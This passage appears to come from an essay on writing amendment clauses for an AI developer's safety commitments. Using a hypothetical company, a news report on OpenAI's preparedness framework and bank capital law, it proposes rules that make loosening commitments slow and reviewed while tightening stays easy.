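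OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said it was applying tougher safeguards, so a ban on changing the rules for existing models would have been a mistake. A commitment should treat tightening differently from loosening. Halden could lengthen the wait for a model already in training, but not shorten it.

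Notice alone does not provide this protection. Suppose Halden trains a model from 1 March to 30 June, so that its 60-day wait ends on 29 August. On 1 May the managers publish a change that abolishes the wait, with 90 days' notice. The change takes effect on 30 July, and Halden can use the model 30 days early. Notice alone would prevent this only if it were longer than the whole training run and wait, which last 181 days here. Exempting every model whose training began before the change took effect is simpler, and 90 days' notice is then enough for rivals to respond.

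Halden might try to avoid this by retraining an old model slightly and calling it new. The rule should also cover any model that starts from the parameters of an exempt one, at least for a year.

The bank law lets an outside body change its numbers within limits. Congress set 2% as the lowest permissible threshold for the weakest category, and regulators chose most of the other ratios. That floor limited how far regulators could weaken the rule, but it didn't ensure that anyone improved it. GAO and others had pointed out since the 1990s that capital was a late indicator, and in 2011 GAO was still recommending additional triggers. Whoever controls an AI company's numbers should have a deadline for confirming or replacing them. If the deadline passes without a decision, the fourfold trigger could fall to threefold, which would give a company that dislikes the stricter number a reason to make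 sure the review happens.

Halden's amendment clause might read:

> The board may tighten this commitment at any time, including for a model already in training. To loosen it, the board needs the outside reviewer's consent and must publish the new text 90 days before it takes effect. The looser terms will not apply to any model whose training began before that date, or to any model built from its parameters within the following year. The board and the reviewer will confirm or replace each number every 12 months. If they do not, the compute multiple will fall from four to three.

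The outside reviewer needs a contract that Halden cannot end during the notice period, since otherwise the board could replace a reviewer who refused consent. Some changes will be hard to classify, such as replacing a test in the annex with one that is harder in some ways and easier in others. If the board and the reviewer disagree about such a change, Halden should treat it as a loosening and keep using both tests until the 90 days have passed.
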